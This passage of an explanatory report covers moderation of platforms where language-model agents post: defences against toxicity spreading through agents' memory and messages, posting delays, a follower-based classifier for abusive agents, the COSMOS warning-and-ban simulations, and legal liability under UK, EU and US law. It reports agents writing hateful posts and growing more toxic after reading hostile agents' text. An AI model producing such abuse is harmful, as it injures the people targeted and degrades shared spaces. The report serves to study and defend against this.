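The team then compared several defences on 200 pairs of discussions with a small Llama 3.1 model. The last column shows how much the later agents' average toxicity rose when the first agent was hostile.

| Defence | Toxicity of the final reply | Increase in later agents' toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.130 |
| Filter on finished replies | 0.020 | 0.061 |
| Cleaning the memory | 0.080 | 0.081 |
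| Cleaning the messages agents read | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Cleaning both | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Cleaning both, plus further training of the model | 0.011 | 0.006 |

The output filter made the final reply look almost as clean as the best defences did, but it only halved the spread of toxicity because later agents still read the hostile text. In the GPT-4o-mini discussions, rewriting toxic messages before summarising them removed nearly all of the hidden effect, while rewriting the finished summary left most of it.

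Detoxify both triggered the cleaning and scored the results, so any abuse it missed would have been neither cleaned nor counted. Still, the practical advice is sound. A platform that blocks a post should also keep it out of every agent's memory, including the memory of the agent that wrote it.

### Filtering and delaying finished posts

A filter on finished posts works regardless of what caused the abuse, so it is hard to do without. Its weakness is that the detector may do much worse on one model's text than on another's, as HateBench found.

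Delaying doubtful posts gives the operator time to check them more carefully. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) tested delays on simulated versions of three cascades in which a hateful post spreads from account to account, and of one harmless cascade for comparison. Delays of 5–30 minutes prevented less than 1.5% of the activity. A six-hour delay prevented 42% of the hateful spread, but also 13% of the harmless spread.

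The same study tried limiting the 10% of accounts that amplify posts the most. In dense networks, this reduced hateful cascades by 7.5–12.9% and harmless activity by 5.7%, but it made one cascade in a sparse network grow. By the study's own figures, the six-hour hold looks better. It prevented about 3.2% of hateful spread for every 1% of harmless spread lost, compared with 1.3–2.3% for limiting amplifiers, although the study presents limiting amplifiers as the best trade-off among its four strategies. Six hours would be a long wait for people in a conversation. It may be more acceptable on a site where the accounts are programs, although the people watching might lose interest.

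Leaving moderation to the agents doesn't seem to work. Moltbook's agents almost never downvoted, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that they enforced community norms in other ways.

### Finding abusive agents from their followers

Zhu and colleagues tried to find abusive agents on Chirper.ai without reading their posts. They called an agent abusive if at least 20% of its texts were abusive. These agents had slightly more followers than others (32.6 on average, against 28.7) and followed slightly fewer accounts. Their connections were less likely to be connected to one another.

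The researchers trained a classifier on these features and on PageRank, which is higher for accounts whose followers also have many followers. The classifier had a recall of 0.83, a precision of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.72. They suggest that platform managers could use it to find suspicious agents efficiently.

Those figures come from a sample in which half the agents were abusive. A program that flagged every agent in that sample would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.72 is a small improvement on flagging everyone.

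On the real network, only 1,541 of the 45,415 active agents (3.4%) were abusive. The classifier would catch about 1,280 of them. Its precision of 0.63 in the balanced sample implies that it flagged about 49% of the other agents there. At that rate, it would also flag about 21,400 such agents on the whole network. Only about 6% of the roughly 22,680 agents it flagged would meet the definition of abusive, though some of the rest would have written a little abuse.

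Suspending every flagged agent would shut down half the site. At most, the classifier could help an operator choose whose posts to check first, but an operator that has all the posts can run a detector on them without it. The classifier would also not help with new agents, because they have few connections.

### COSMOS: the same conversation with and without moderation

An operator that finds an abusive agent can warn or ban it. *Evaluating Online Moderation via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) compared these options in COSMOS, a simulator designed to study the moderation of human users, with language models playing the users.

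COSMOS runs each conversation twice, once with moderation and once without, keeping the agents, their order, the topics and the random choices the same. In the moderated version, an agent that writes something scoring above 0.6 on Perspective receives a warning, which stays in its input from then on. If the agent becomes politer, others may reply more politely too, and the comparison includes this indirect effect.

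The experiment had 30 agents with ages, incomes, political views and personality traits drawn from survey and Reddit data. All ran on an uncensored version of SOLAR-10B, an open-weight model. Some received a standard warning. The model wrote the personalised warnings in the role of a moderator who had read the agent's profile and its toxic post. The moderator's tone was free, empathetic or authoritative. Fidone and colleagues also tested bans after an agent's second, third, fifth or ninth toxic text.

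They ran five simulations and measured the change in total toxicity, the sum of all the scores. The table gives averages over the five. Because a ban also removes posts, the last column shows the toxicity per remaining post.

| Moderation | Change in total toxicity | Content lost | Change per remaining post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard warning | −2% | 0% | −2% |
| Personalised, free tone | −8% | 0% | −8% |
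| Personalised, empathetic | −3% | 0% | −3% |
| Personalised, authoritative | −2% | 0% | −2% |
| Ban after second toxic text | −53% | 45% | −15% |
| Ban after third | −40% | 32% | −12% |
| Ban after fifth | −23% | 16% | −8% |
| Ban after ninth | −6% | 4% | −2% |

Fidone and colleagues conclude that personalised warnings are more effective than standard ones. Only the free-tone version clearly supports this, since the authoritative version did no better than the standard warning. Even the free-tone version had no effect in one of the five runs, and three of its four reductions were significant only at the lenient 10% level. It reduced toxicity per remaining post about as much as a ban after the fifth toxic text, without removing anything. The strictest ban reduced toxicity far more, but over half of what it removed was harmless.

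The personalised warnings also differed from the standard one in two ways, because the moderator saw both the agent's profile and the offending post. A warning based on the post alone might have worked just as well, in which case a platform could send useful warnings without profiling anyone.

The simulation is weak evidence about people. The agents' toxicity closely matched that of real Reddit users, but the team had picked the instructions that gave the best match. The simulation also exaggerated the effect of personality, with a correlation of −0.32 between agreeableness and toxicity, compared with −0.18 in the real data. Nobody compared the agents' reactions to warnings with those of real users. These may differ because a person can ignore or resent a warning, while a language model has it in its input every time it writes and has usually learned to follow instructions.

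Simulated users can also be too agreeable. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, models with safety training often drift towards consensus in simulated discussions instead of sustaining the conflict found on real platforms. Fidone's team avoided this by using an uncensored model, but an uncensored model may be hostile in ways that people aren't.

These objections matter less for an LLM-run platform, since its users are language models with written profiles. Warning an agent amounts to changing its instructions, which COSMOS tests fairly directly. However, the results come from 30 agents on one small model. An operator could repeat the experiment with its own models and descriptions before sending any warnings.

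In another COSMOS experiment, the researchers put the five most toxic agents in a conversation with only the least toxic one. The agents, including the least toxic one, became markedly more toxic than they had been in the full group of 30. An operator that quarantines hostile agents should probably also keep them apart from each other.

### Who answers in law for an agent's post

A court can't fine an agent, so the law has to look to its creator, the platform or the developer of the model.

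In Britain, the *Online Safety Act 2023* places duties on services where one user can encounter content from another. Content that a user generates with an automated tool counts as that user's. A bot can also count as a user if it interacts with users' content and the provider of the service doesn't control it. Moltbook's agents seem to qualify, since they run on their owners' computers. Chirper.ai's agents are a harder case because the company runs the models, but the people who create the agents could still count as users generating content with a tool.

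Ofcom interprets the UK Online Safety Act broadly. Its open letter of November 2024, signed by its interim head of online safety, Lindsey Fussell, set out how the Act applies to chatbots. The letter also covers platforms where users create their own chatbots (Inside Global Tech, *Ofcom explains how the UK Online Safety Act will apply*, 2025). An operator therefore probably can't avoid the Act on the grounds that a machine wrote the posts.

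A platform's duties concern its systems and don't make it the author of each post. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that providers must assess and reduce the risk of harm to their users. They must also remove illegal content once they know of it. Under the Online Safety Act, a provider judging whether a bot's post is illegal must consider the conduct and state of mind of whoever it can assume controls the bot. Many hate speech offences require intent, which is easier to infer if the bot's creator asked for hatred than if they wrote a harmless description. Some hateful posts by bots with harmless descriptions may therefore be legal.

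A developer that only supplies the model has no duties under the Act for posts on someone else's platform. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) says the Act covers a chatbot in three cases, when it is a service where users interact, a search service, or a publisher of pornography. Ofcom's investigation over Grok, described in Mondaq's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, is therefore an investigation of X.

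Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting service isn't liable for a user's illegal content as long as it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly once it does. The user must be a person or an organisation, so an agent can't be one, but its creator can. The protection is meant for neutral hosts, and a company that runs the model, adds standing instructions and selects what each agent reads may have trouble claiming to be neutral. The Act has no specific rule for this situation. Other EU and national laws determine which speech is illegal, and the Act doesn't treat a developer as a host merely for supplying a model.

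American law is less settled. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a platform from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, and it counts any person or company responsible, even in part, for creating the information as a provider. A platform could argue that the agent's creator provided the post by writing the agent's description. A plaintiff could answer that the platform helped to create the post by running the model. Courts have not decided between these arguments. Most hate speech is lawful in the United States under the First Amendment, so a lawsuit over an agent's post would more likely concern a threat or a false accusation.
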